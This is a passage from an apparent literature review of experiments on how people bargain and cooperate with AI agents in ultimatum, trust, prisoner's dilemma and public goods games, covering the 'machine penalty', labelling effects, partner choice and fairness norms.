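In the preprint of this study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) estimated that these reactions would reduce proposers' expected earnings by 10.1% and responders' by 10.4%. They matched the offers people made to an AI with the thresholds people set for an AI, as if two people were playing and each thought the other was ChatGPT. Every accepted offer pays out the full 10 units, so a loss of about 10% on both sides means that about 10% fewer deals would go through. For example, if a proposer lowers an offer from 5 units to 4, every responder who insists on 5 will reject it.

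The 10% estimate leaves out ChatGPT's own choices. ChatGPT made higher offers than people did and accepted lower ones, and when the journal version includes those choices, average earnings rise in both roles. The estimate therefore measures the change in people's own behaviour, not the total effect of bringing AI into bargaining.

### Ten rounds against GPT-5.4

Dvorak and colleagues' participants received no feedback between games, so they could not learn what ChatGPT would accept. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargained for ten rounds and received immediate replies. They were split into three groups of 26. Participants in one group bargained with each other, and those in the other two bargained with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI.

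Each round had up to three stages. Player 1 offered player 2 a share of 100 points. Player 2 could accept or make a counteroffer, and player 1 could accept that or make a final offer. Each delay cut the value of player 1's points by 40% and player 2's by 60%. Participants played a randomly assigned role in each round.

If both players cared only about points, player 1 would offer 16 points to player 2, but almost no one made an offer that low. The prediction comes from working backward. In the final stage, player 1 could keep almost everything, which would be worth 36 points after two delays. Player 1 would therefore accept 60 points in the second stage, which would also be worth 36 after one delay. That would leave player 2 with 40 points, worth 16 after the delay, so player 2 should accept 16 at the start.

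| | People only | AI partner | AI partner whose earnings could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average stage reached (no agreement counts as 4) | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| Rounds without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

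People offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered each other, close to the 2.8-point gap in Dvorak and colleagues' study. The 3.5-point gap cannot come from asking the same person for offers to both humans and the AI, because each participant met only one kind of partner. The difference is statistically significant, although the 130 offers in each condition came from only 26 people.

Agreements with the AI did not come significantly earlier or later than agreements between people. They did come earlier when the AI's earnings could go to a person.

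### What people learned from the AI's refusals

In all three groups, opening offers fell over the ten rounds. People who played GPT-5.4 had little reason to raise theirs. In the first AI group, the model refused 20 of 130 opening offers, so each participant saw less than one refusal on average.

GPT-5.4's refusals were also mild punishments. When people refused each other's opening offers, both players ended with nothing in 11 of the 15 rounds. When GPT-5.4 refused an offer, it made a counteroffer averaging 58 points, worth about 35 to the human proposer after the delay. Suppose the model always accepts 40 and a proposer considers offering 35 instead. In an ordinary ultimatum game, the lower offer earns less on average if the model refuses it more than 8% of the time. If the model follows each refusal with a counteroffer of 58, that threshold rises to about 17%.

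This may help explain why human first movers averaged 56 points against the AI and 51 against people, even though the AI refused opening offers slightly more often than people did. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between roles to the first mover's advantage, which was stronger against the AI.

Participants who faced the AI were also somewhat more likely to say that they had probed for the lowest offer their partner would accept, though the difference was only marginally significant. Abbink and colleagues suggested that proposers who expect to learn the response at once do something similar. An AI that occasionally refuses low offers but then settles generously may encourage such probing.

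### Offers from an AI proposer

On average, Dvorak and colleagues' participants demanded 41.7 points from ChatGPT and 41.2 from a person, a statistically significant but tiny difference. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people consider it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer than a person's, which is consistent with participants demanding slightly more from ChatGPT.

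People may be more willing to accept a very low offer from a machine than from a person. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 626 online participants each received a single offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, supposedly from either a person or a recently developed AI. Of those who believed the offer came from an AI, 49.2% accepted it, compared with 37.5% of those who believed it came from a person. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* describes an earlier finding that people refused offers less often when they thought they were playing a computer.

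The paper on the 10-cent experiment suggests that people see AI as driven by reason and respond in kind by taking the money. Participants did rate the AI as more driven by reason, and these ratings statistically accounted for the difference in acceptance. However, they gave the ratings after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. People may also find a low offer less insulting when it comes from a machine. Fu and colleagues' participants reported less anger and disappointment when they bargained with the AI.

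The thresholds people set for ChatGPT varied more than those they set for people (a standard deviation of 16 points compared with 15). If some people accept almost anything from a machine while others demand more than usual, the average threshold could rise slightly even as more people accept an offer of 10. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments used different participants and different ways of asking.

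Fu and colleagues found no overall difference in how often people accepted offers below 50 from the AI and from each other. But GPT-5.4 opened with 40 in 128 of 130 rounds when its earnings went to nobody, so the result concerns offers close to 40, and people might treat an AI's offer of 10 or 20 differently. In the last five rounds, participants were more likely to accept the AI's offers than comparable offers from people, so any readiness to punish the AI did not grow with experience.

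Fu and colleagues also report that every refusal of the AI's opening offer left the responder with fewer points than accepting would have, compared with 11 of 15 refusals between people. This difference probably comes from the AI's nearly constant offer rather than from a special resentment of the machine. After one delay, even all 100 points are worth only 40 to player 2, so someone who refuses 40 and gives the other side anything in a counteroffer must end up with less.

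Other experiments found more resistance to AI proposers. According to Fu and colleagues, people in a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from people, but refused favourable ones less often. *For What It's Worth* let responders among its 480 participants choose their bargaining partner, and many preferred a person to an autonomous AI even when that choice cost them money. People who dislike bargaining with a machine could avoid its influence by choosing other partners, however they respond to its offers when they do bargain with it.

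### Who gets the AI's money

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. It also made little difference whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its own gains, or whether participants were told how it worked. However, people were more willing to give up a higher payoff when the algorithm's earnings benefited a person.

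The following table compares four of the experiments. Amounts are out of 100.

| | Rounds with feedback | Who received the AI's earnings | Offers to the AI | Responses to the AI's offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues | None | A person | 45.3, against 48.1 to people | Average threshold 41.7, against 41.2 for people |
| Fu and colleagues | 10 | Nobody in one condition, possibly a person in another | About 38, against 41.7 to people | Similar acceptance overall; higher if a person could benefit |
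| Ozkes and colleagues | None | A person in some conditions | Little general difference | Little general difference |
| *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* | None | Nobody specified | Not tested | 49% accepted 10, against 38% from people |

Differences in who receives the machine's earnings could explain some of the conflicting results. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* compared several payment rules among 1,198 participants. People were considerably more generous and more likely to return favours when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew nobody would. When the researchers said nothing about where the money went, people showed little concern for the machine and tended to hold self-serving beliefs about where it went. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* summary, naming a human recipient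 in the dictator game almost doubled the willingness to share compared with saying nothing.

However, the penalty can persist even when a person receives the AI's earnings. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people offered less when ChatGPT decided, even though its earnings went to a real person. This suggests that who makes the decision matters separately from who gets the money.

Fu and colleagues' second AI condition shows most clearly how a beneficiary affects proposers and responders. Each participant had a 50% chance of being paid the earnings of an AI that had played the same role against someone else, so participants' decisions could affect another person's pay through the AI. Acceptance of offers below 50 rose from 86.0% to 97.6%, but average offers to the AI hardly changed. The lack of a response from proposers is quite striking, because the rule halved what they could expect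 to lose by offering more and gave someone else a chance of benefiting.

Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own payment might depend on the AI's earnings. To avoid steering them, the researchers did not explain that the AI's points might go to someone else. Most participants understood the rule, but many said it had little effect on their decisions. Anyone who thought they might be paid the earnings of the AI they were facing would have had a selfish reason to accept its offers. A condition that told participants plainly that another person might receive the AI's points would be a better test.

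In commercial bargaining, the AI usually earns money for a company. Someone who pictures an employee or a small business owner behind the software may reject offers less often than someone who pictures nobody. People would then accept more low offers from an AI proposer, but they might still make no better offers to an AI responder.

### When people do not know who is deciding

Dvorak and colleagues also had conditions in which participants knew their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT but could not tell whether this had happened. Participants made about the same offers and set about the same thresholds as when they knew a person was deciding. They expected others to use ChatGPT, so this was not because they assumed everyone was deciding for themselves.

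Winter and Zamir also found no significant effect from telling participants that some partners might be programs. However, the expected effect in the ultimatum game is small. If participants had averaged their offers to humans and to ChatGPT, assuming that 41% of partners were ChatGPT (the average rate of delegation when its use was hidden), their offers would have fallen by only about 1 point out of 100.

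People who cannot tell that a responder is an AI would therefore offer it roughly what they offer each other. Its refusals would also change what they expect from partners in general, as happened in Winter and Zamir's experiment.

An AI's involvement is easier to hide when the AI only states a number. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, 647 judges tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. In the ultimatum game, they did no better than chance when they saw only the decisions, but did better than chance once they also read the written reasons. ChatGPT's reasons tended to be more technical than people's. The study used a version from January 2023, and newer models may be harder to recognise. But an agent that uses explanations to persuade people of a fair split also gives them more chances to notice that it is a machine.

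People also handed slightly more decisions to AI when others could not tell (41%) than when they could (38%). Mandatory labels could therefore change how many AI agents people deploy, as well as how others treat those agents. Dvorak and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some transparency about AI-generated content, and argue that these rules should be accompanied by efforts to build trust, such as independent testing.

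### Differences between countries

The machine penalty may vary by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the United States and Japan in two games where players choose between self-interest and mutual benefit. Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, but this tendency to exploit cooperative machines was absent in Japan. A statement from Karpus's university, LMU (*Philosophy*), suggests that the difference arises because people in the West feel guilty about exploiting a person but not a machine, whereas people in Japan feel guilty about both.

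Fu and colleagues' results weaken the claim that people in Japan treat machines and people alike, because their participants in Osaka offered the AI less than they offered each other. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that a selfish player in Karpus and colleagues' games takes advantage of a partner who tries to cooperate, whereas a proposer in bargaining can see a low offer as a fair attempt to get a good deal from a partner who is free to refuse. In one of Fu and colleagues' conditions, nobody received the AI's earnings, which might also have lowered offers, but offers were just as low when a person could benefit.

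The Osaka participants were mostly students in science, engineering and medicine, and 86% used ChatGPT regularly, so familiarity with AI or education could matter as much as nationality. None of these bargaining experiments ran the same ultimatum game in several countries with the same AI, so a penalty measured in one country is weak evidence about how much influence an AI responder would have in another.

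### What the penalty does to an AI responder's leverage

If an AI responder always refuses offers below its threshold, a lower first offer does not have to weaken its position. A proposer who starts lower gets more refusals before raising the offer.

Suppose a proposer starts out believing that partners refuse 1 in 20 offers like theirs, and adds each new result to that count. The AI refuses anything below 50. Someone who offers 40 expects to earn more by switching to 50 once they put the chance of refusal above one-sixth, which takes three refusals. Someone who offers the AI only 35 gives up more by switching, so they need to put the chance above 23%, which takes five refusals. In this example, the machine penalty delays the switch by two rounds, and the AI's owner loses two more deals.

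This works only if people meet the AI repeatedly and its refusals are credible. Dvorak and colleagues' participants could not learn because they received no feedback, and neither could participants in the experiments with a single game. Fu and colleagues' participants could learn, but GPT-5.4 seldom refused and then offered generous terms, so we can learn little from the experiment about what a stricter AI would do. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, offer some evidence that consequences can overcome the penalty, though in cooperation rather than bargaining. An AI's conduct may also matter, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*.

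Even a strict AI might only raise the offers it receives to roughly what people already offer each other. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, an AI that insisted on 40 could have raised the average offer it received from 38 to 40, but people were already offering each other about 42. To raise offers between people, an AI would have to demand more than people already offer each other, and people would have to make higher offers to each other as well as to the AI.

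In Cimpeanu and Stewart's model, a fixed discount against machines makes that second step automatic. Dvorak and colleagues measured a discount of about 6%, and Fu and colleagues measured one of 8%. If these discounts stayed fixed, an AI that taught people to offer it 45 would lead them to offer each other 48 or 49, but none of these experiments tests whether the discounts would stay fixed.

The penalty is small compared with the roughly 10-point shifts in Winter and Zamir's experiment. Labelling lowers the first offer, but the bigger threat to an AI responder's leverage is probably that people can then tell which partners the lesson applies to.

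### What it does to an AI proposer's leverage

Dislike of machines is unlikely to make people reject many deals with a Samaritan AI that offers everyone 50. But the AI's influence under strong selection was already close to zero, and accepting its offers more readily gives people no new reason to become strict.

The Discriminatory AI's influence depends on people applying the same threshold to machines as to other people. Dvorak and colleagues' averages for the two differ by less than one point, which suggests that people do so at first. These averages do not show that people would continue to do so once they benefited from being strict with a machine.

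The gap is larger for very low offers, and it affects what the AI should try to predict. The acceptance rates for 10 cents imply that at least 12% of people would refuse such an offer from a person but accept it from an AI. If the AI predicts how each person will respond to *it*, it would offer these people 10, and they would gain nothing from refusing low offers from other people. If it instead predicts how they respond to *people*, it would offer them 50 and so reward those refusals. This would support a human norm better, but the AI's owner would pay 40 points more than necessary in each of these deals.

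An AI proposer built only to earn money might have slightly less reason to be fair than a human one. At the acceptance rates in that experiment, offering 10 out of 100 earns an AI about 44 points on average and a person about 34. An equal split earns either of them 50, assuming everyone accepts it. The low offer would earn the AI more than that if its acceptance rate rose from 49% to above 56%. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people became more accepting of the AI's offers with practice. If the same happened with offers of 10, an AI that learned from its results could settle on much lower offers than people make to each other.

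## Group bargaining and repeated games with AI partners

In a two-player game, a person who dislikes bargaining with a machine can offer it less or refuse its offers. In a group, they can also make a deal with someone else. This weakens a strict AI responder, because a proposer loses little from its refusal if another partner is available. Repeated dealings could help or hurt the AI, since people may learn that it is a good partner or that they do better without it.

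### Three players, two of whom can close a deal

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group divided 12 points. Players moved freely around a grid in which each cell stood for one division of the points. Once two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the deal was final. The third player could join them during those ten seconds and receive the share that cell gave them, or stay out and get nothing. Each point's value fell steadily from 25.5 pence at the start of a round to zero after two minutes.

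Every player was human, but some were labelled as AI on screen. Players saw their opponents' labels but did not know their own. Groups and labels stayed the same for all ten rounds. The table shows the results for groups that contained both labels.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
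| Average earnings when part of the deal | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less overall. In their first proposal of a round, people gave an opponent labelled AI 0.73 points less than one labelled Human. This is equivalent to about 6 points out of 100, roughly twice the gap in the two-player experiments.

Some of that gap arises because a proposer who faces one Human and one AI can build a deal around the Human and leave little for the AI. But players labelled Human also offered less in their first proposals when both opponents were labelled AI. They kept about 7 of the 12 points for themselves, compared with about 6 when both opponents were labelled Human.

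A single player labelled AI did worst, earning 25% less than the two labelled Human. When two players were labelled AI, they earned 13% less than the one Human. The label mostly changed how money was divided and had little effect on the total. Average earnings per player were about £0.80 in all-Human groups and in both kinds of mixed group, and £0.77 when everyone was labelled AI.

### Left out, or included on worse terms

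Godazgar and colleagues attribute 29% of the earnings gap to players labelled AI being left out of deals more often, and 71% to their receiving less when they were included. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Baranski and colleagues with the same bargaining structure, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out.

The gap was there even when all three players agreed, which happened in 58% of deals. The rules help explain how someone can agree to so little. After two players have settled on a cell, the third has a few seconds to accept their share, and the other two lose nothing if the third refuses. Players who joined last got 2.6 points less than those who reached the cell first. Players labelled AI were not clearly more likely to join last, but they got about half a point less than Humans who joined at the same point in the order.

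In two-player deals, where each partner is essential, there was little sign that players labelled AI received less. People who could have made a deal with a partner of either label kept an average of 5.4 points with an AI partner and 5.3 with a Human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players labelled AI therefore seem to have lost most in deals where they were not essential. However, this comparison covers only completed deals, so it may leave out players labelled AI whose opponents wanted to give them very little.

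People labelled Human also tended to pair off with each other. When they faced one opponent labelled Human and one labelled AI, 63% of their two-player deals were with the Human, compared with 53% for players labelled AI.

The earnings gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds. Among proposers labelled Human, the extra amount they offered other Humans grew by about 0.05 points a round. Proposers under 30 offered Humans 0.86 points more, compared with 0.47 among those aged 50 or over, so the preference does not look like a habit that will disappear with an older generation.

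The gap was also about the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting independently (£0.16 a round) or on behalf of a person (£0.15). However, the estimates are uncertain enough that representing a person could have cut the gap by about half or widened it by nearly as much. In Fu and colleagues' two-player experiment, too, people offered the AI about the same amount whether or not a human might benefit.

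### What labelling people as AI can show

AI agents and people bargain differently, so if an AI earns less, the cause could be how it bargains or how others treat it because they know it is an AI. Godazgar and colleagues separated these causes by randomly labelling human players as AI or human. The two groups were alike on average, and players could not adjust their behaviour to fit their label because they did not know which one they had. The earnings gap between the groups therefore comes from how people treat a partner they believe to be an AI. Only 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the AI label.

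The design does not test how people respond to an AI that bargains differently from a person. The instructions described the AI as trained on human play, and a human actually played its part. Participants had ten rounds to observe this human-like play, but the gap remained. Human-like conduct is apparently not enough to remove the penalty, at least within a short session. An AI that never accepted less than a third, or always proposed an equal split, would give people something new to learn about it.

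The design also cannot separate the possible motives for offering the AI less. People may have expected it to settle for less, or thought it deserved less. Players could not talk to each other, so those labelled AI could not explain what they wanted or promise anything.

### A refusal matters less when there is another partner

The consequences for a strict AI follow from a small change to the calculation at the start of this reference. With a convention of 40 out of 100, offering 50 paid better there once the share *f* of machines that refuse anything less exceeded one-sixth. Now suppose a proposer can take a refused offer to a second responder at no cost. The low offer then fails only if both responders are machines, which happens with probability *f*², so it earns

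$$60\,(1-f^2)$$

This falls below 50 only when *f* exceeds about 41%. If the convention is an offer of 10, the required share rises from four-ninths to two-thirds. Each additional responder the proposer can approach raises the required share further.

Labeling the AI agent puts it at a disadvantage, because a proposer can skip it and make an offer to a person instead. This leaves the convention among people unchanged.

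In the three-player game, a strict AI that arrives last has no bargaining power, because the other two players finish their deal as planned even if it rejects its share. It can insist on good terms only when it is one of the two players a deal needs, and even then its partner can move to another cell and settle with the third player.

A strict AI could make up for some of this by closing deals quickly. In mixed groups, deals closed roughly 22 seconds into the round, when points had lost about 18% of their value. Closing five seconds sooner would have made a deal worth about 5% more, so a partner who would otherwise get 6 points could give up about 0.3 of a point and be no worse off. That is a small amount, but companies may well accept firmer terms from software that settles in minutes instead of weeks.

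The problem also disappears if people cannot avoid the AI. A job applicant may have to go through one employer's software, and a small supplier may have only one large customer. If the AI refuses their offer, they have no one else to deal with, as the two-player models assume. An AI responder's leverage therefore depends on how many alternatives people have as well as on how many AI agents there are.

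### People learn to choose a generous AI

If strictness drives partners away, generosity may attract them. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 975 people. In each round, one person, the selector, had 10 points and two candidates to choose from. The selector could keep the points or give them to one candidate, who then received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates one question and read their replies.

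Most groups had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bots running on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The bots' instructions explained the rules but gave no advice on strategy. The bots returned about 19 points out of 30, while human candidates returned 11 or 12.

When icons showed who was a bot, selectors avoided the bots at first. In the first two of ten rounds, they chose a bot 36% of the time and a person 53% of the time. In the second half, they chose a bot 54% of the time and a person 39%. Selectors expected the bots to return at least as much as people did from the start, so low expectations don't explain their early reluctance. They seem to have preferred a human partner until they saw that choosing people earned them less.

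In games of nine or ten rounds without labels, selectors showed no preference for bots, even though the bots' replies were more than twice as long as people's. Always choosing the longer reply would have meant picking a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. In an 18-round version, selectors chose bots more often than people in the second half, but they also increasingly kept their points.

### Generosity changed expectations more than conduct

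Selectors who could not see labels attributed some of the bots' generosity to people, so they came to expect more from people even as people became less generous. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference version of the first two experiments by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, reports that in the first round these selectors expected human candidates to return 11.8 points, and the candidates returned 12.9. By the last round, selectors expected 13.7 and human candidates returned 9.7.

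A hidden AI can raise people's expectations of each other without improving their behavior, which may lead to disappointment instead of a better norm. In the 18-round experiment, selectors with less accurate expectations were also more likely to stop investing.

Competing with bots did not make human candidates more generous. With unlabeled bots in the group, they returned about as much as candidates in all-human groups. When the bots were labeled, human candidates were chosen less often and then returned less, which kept their earnings steady over ten rounds but not over 18.

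The incentives explain why. A candidate who raised their return from 12 points to 19 would keep 11 points instead of 18, and would have to be chosen about 64% more often to earn the same. But selectors could not recognise individual candidates from one round to the next, so extra generosity improved the reputation of human candidates in general and hardly benefited the candidate who returned more.

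In the two-population model of the ultimatum game, Samaritan AI proposers and human proposers never compete for responders. Partner choice would make them compete, but Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that competition will not raise human offers unless people can also build individual reputations, as sellers do on a marketplace that publishes ratings. No one in their experiments could build such a reputation.

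### Why fair agents did better than purely cooperative ones

Wang and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal version 2026) tested how an AI's character affects people's willingness to cooperate with it. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Players got 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got 10. Before each decision, each player sent their partner two messages.

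Some participants played other people, and the rest played agents that ran on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. The cooperative persona put weight on both players' payoffs, and the selfish persona put weight only on the agent's own. The fair persona counted both payoffs but put slightly more weight on the agent's own.

People who knew they were playing a machine cooperated with fair agents about as often as other participants cooperated with people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and about a full standard deviation less with selfish ones. The results were similar when participants were told only that their partner might be a person or a machine.

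Payoffs do not explain why people defected less against fair agents than against cooperative ones. Defecting gains a player 10 points if the partner cooperates and 30 if the partner defects. Cooperative agents always kept their promises, while fair agents sometimes broke them, so defecting was worth slightly more against a fair agent.

Wang and colleagues think people responded to the recognisably human attitude of being willing to cooperate but refusing to be exploited. They found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. But that pattern comes from combining all three personas, and the cooperative agents never broke a promise, so some other difference between the personas could have produced it. To find out, researchers would have to vary how often otherwise identical agents break promises.

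The machine penalty did not vanish completely. People agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with other people, but in general they broke promises to agents more often than promises to people. The fair agents may have matched human partners partly because they were better at getting an agreement.

Participants also earned a bonus for guessing how often others in the same condition had cooperated. Those who had played fair agents gave higher estimates than those who had played people. This is evidence of a shared expectation about how people treat fair machines. It does not show what participants thought they owed each other, or how they would treat a person afterwards.

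### How far the comparison with Samaritan AI goes

Like Samaritan AI proposers, the cooperative agents did poorly, since unconditional kindness gives people no reason to change. But the two games differ in ways that limit the comparison.

A person can exploit a cooperative agent by defecting, which earns the person 80 points and leaves the agent with 10. A responder has no comparable way to exploit a Samaritan proposer, so Samaritan proposers are merely ineffective, whereas the cooperative agent may encourage people to exploit it.

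The fair agent looks more like a strict AI responder, because both withdraw from a partner who treats them badly. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that expects its partner to defect gains by withdrawing, since it gets 40 points if it defects too, rather than the 10 it would get by cooperating, whereas a strict responder that turns down 40 points gets nothing.

The prisoner's dilemma also differs from dividing a fixed sum because the players' choices change the total. Mutual cooperation earns the pair 140 points and mutual defection only 80, so an agent that persuades someone to cooperate makes both of them better off. In the ultimatum game, every accepted offer pays out the same total. An agent that persuades someone to offer it 50 points instead of 40 leaves them with 10 fewer, so people have better reasons to resist.

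Talk may still help a strict AI by making its rule clear. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same chatbot. One exchange of messages before the start raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one further percentage point. Once people could communicate, they cooperated with the AI as much as with a person. The paper explains that the AI states a rule and then follows it, so there is little left to discuss. A responder that announced a minimum offer and always kept to it could be as easy to understand, though people might use that information to avoid the responder.

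### Groups where nobody can single out the AI

Labels may matter less when people cannot direct their behaviour at the AI. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one programmed player in a public goods game. Each player had 100 tokens per round and could contribute any number of them to a common pot. The pot grew by half, and the four players shared it equally. Each token contributed therefore returned 0.375 tokens to its contributor but 1.5 to the group.

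The program gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Participants saw it labelled as a human or an AI. After each round they learned the group's total but not individual contributions.

The 236 participants gave about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end of ten rounds. The label made almost no difference. The estimated gap was 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 5. That margin may be too narrow, because their model accounts for differences between individuals but not for how three people in the same group influence each other. People gave more when they or the others in their group had given more in the previous round.

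What the program did also made no clear difference. A program that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises the average amount given by the other three players in a person's group by 33 tokens. The regression suggests that people give about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token in that average, so the immediate effect would be under 5 tokens, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The AI was one quiet member of a group and could not refuse anything.

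The researchers then asked about norms directly. Participants rated contributions on a four-point scale of social appropriateness. Giving nothing scored 1.3, giving 50 tokens scored 3.2, and giving 75 or 100 scored about 3.45. Participants also estimated what others had given, with a median answer of 41 tokens that matched the true median, and what others thought people should give, with a median answer of 46. None of these measures differed significantly between labels. People with an AI in their group were only slightly less likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour to what the group expected.

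To test persistence, Mutzner and colleagues had each participant play a single prisoner's dilemma, supposedly with another member of the group. People who had contributed more, or whose groups had, were more likely to cooperate, and the AI label again made no difference. The method is useful for testing whether behaviour carries over from a group, but the result is weak evidence about AI agents as norm-setters. The program had not noticeably changed what people did in the first game, so there was no new norm to carry over. The link between the two games may also exist because some people were generous in both.

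### When experience overcomes the label

The label's effect persisted in one of these experiments, reversed in another and was not detectable in a third. What people were able to learn in each experiment may explain the differences.

| | Could people treat the AI differently? | Did the AI act differently from people? | Could people see what the AI did? | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
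| Godazgar and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | AI earned less throughout |
| Jiang and colleagues, with labels | Yes | Yes, more generous | Yes | Against the AI at first, then in its favour |
| Mutzner and colleagues | No | Depended on its rule | No, only the group total | None found |

People's experience with an AI partner outweighed its label when the AI treated them noticeably better than humans did and they could tell which results came from the AI. In the three-player bargaining game, people could see what each partner did, but partners labelled AI were no better than the others, so people who initially preferred partners labelled Human lost little and had no reason to change. In the public goods game, people could not give the AI less without giving everyone less.

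On this account, a strict AI would be at a disadvantage when people can choose their partners and see the results, because they would learn that they earn less with it than with a person. Their initial bias against machines would then grow instead of fading. None of these experiments tested a strict AI alongside human alternatives, so this prediction rests on the opposite case, in which people learned to seek out a generous AI.

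An AI that is firm about the split might still be worth choosing as a partner if it is faster or more reliable than people. Jiang and colleagues' bots kept their promises while human candidates often did not, and selectors who could see which candidates were bots learned to believe the bots' promises and discount people's. A strict AI with that reputation might keep its partners. To change the norm among people, it would also have to get those partners to use its terms in deals without it.

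## Norm surveys and carryover to dealings between people

People can give a strict AI what it demands without thinking the AI deserves it, and they can accept low offers that they consider wrong. Researchers therefore measure what people think is appropriate separately from what they do. Surveys suggest that people accept a machine's right to refuse an unfair offer. Experiments show that dealing with a machine can change how people treat the next person they meet, often for the worse, but most of these experiments measured carryover only within a single short session.

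### Paying people to report the norm

If researchers ask people whether an offer is fair, they can give a high-minded answer without giving up any money. Krupka and Weber (2013) devised a task that pays participants for identifying the shared view. Each participant rates how socially appropriate an action is, on a four-point scale from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". The experimenter then picks one of the rated actions at random and pays a bonus if the participant chose the same rating as most others. Someone who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but expects most people to condemn it, has the best chance of earning the bonus by rating it inappropriate.

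The task therefore measures what people believe others consider appropriate, which is close to a fairness norm, but it cannot show how many people privately agree.

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou ran the task with representative samples from two countries. In the United Kingdom, 1,153 people rated the 11 whole-pound ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others read that the person had left the choice to a language model. In the United States, 1,505 people rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. In one version both players were people, in another a language model acted for the proposer, and in a third it acted for the responder.

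The table shows how much the average rating changed when a machine replaced a person. The scale runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.67.

| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | A machine making this split (dictator game) | A person refusing this offer from a machine | A machine refusing this offer from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
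| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

In the dictator game, the differences are statistically significant for amounts from 0 to 7. For refusing a machine's offer, they are significant only from 6 upwards. None of the differences in the last column is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### What people let a machine do

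The overall finding that refusing a machine's offer is more appropriate than refusing a person's comes from offers of more than half. It therefore cannot explain why Dvorak and colleagues' participants, whose average thresholds were below half, demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from people.

Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a machine giving away too much of its user's money. Refusing such an offer is an odd response, though, because it leaves the user with nothing instead of a little. People may instead just be less sure of the rule when a machine proposes. Refusing an offer of 0 seemed slightly less appropriate than usual and refusing an offer of 10 slightly more appropriate, as would happen if more participants were guessing. In actual play, Borthakur and colleagues found the opposite pattern for generous offers.

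People thus disapprove of an AI proposer that makes low offers, but they don't think its offers deserve to be refused more often than a person's. Participants rated an equal split highest whoever proposed it, but they rated it 0.20 lower when a machine did. That drop is about as large as the one for an offer of 4 and larger than the one for an offer of 0, although ratings for giving nothing probably had little room to fall. Participants seem to object at least partly to leaving the decision to a machine, whatever it decides.

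The results are more encouraging for AI responders. Participants did not see it as wrong for a machine to turn down a person's offer. If they had, they might have treated its refusals as a malfunction and learned only what the machine accepts. There is a hint of reluctance about low offers, where refusals matter most, but the difference of 0.1 is less than a sixth of a step on the scale. The machine in the survey was also acting for a person who had asked it to, and people might be less accepting of a company's software that refuses job applicants' terms.

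None of this shows that a machine's conduct can change a norm, because participants rated machines without first bargaining with them. A more direct test would have people bargain with an AI and then rate offers between two humans. Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game came fairly close to this test, and an AI label made no difference to the ratings.

### Getting used to high or low offers

Song and colleagues' model leaves out the possibility that people get used to a Samaritan AI's generous offers and come to resent lower ones. The best evidence for this possibility comes from an experiment without AI in *What Makes a Price Fair* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018).

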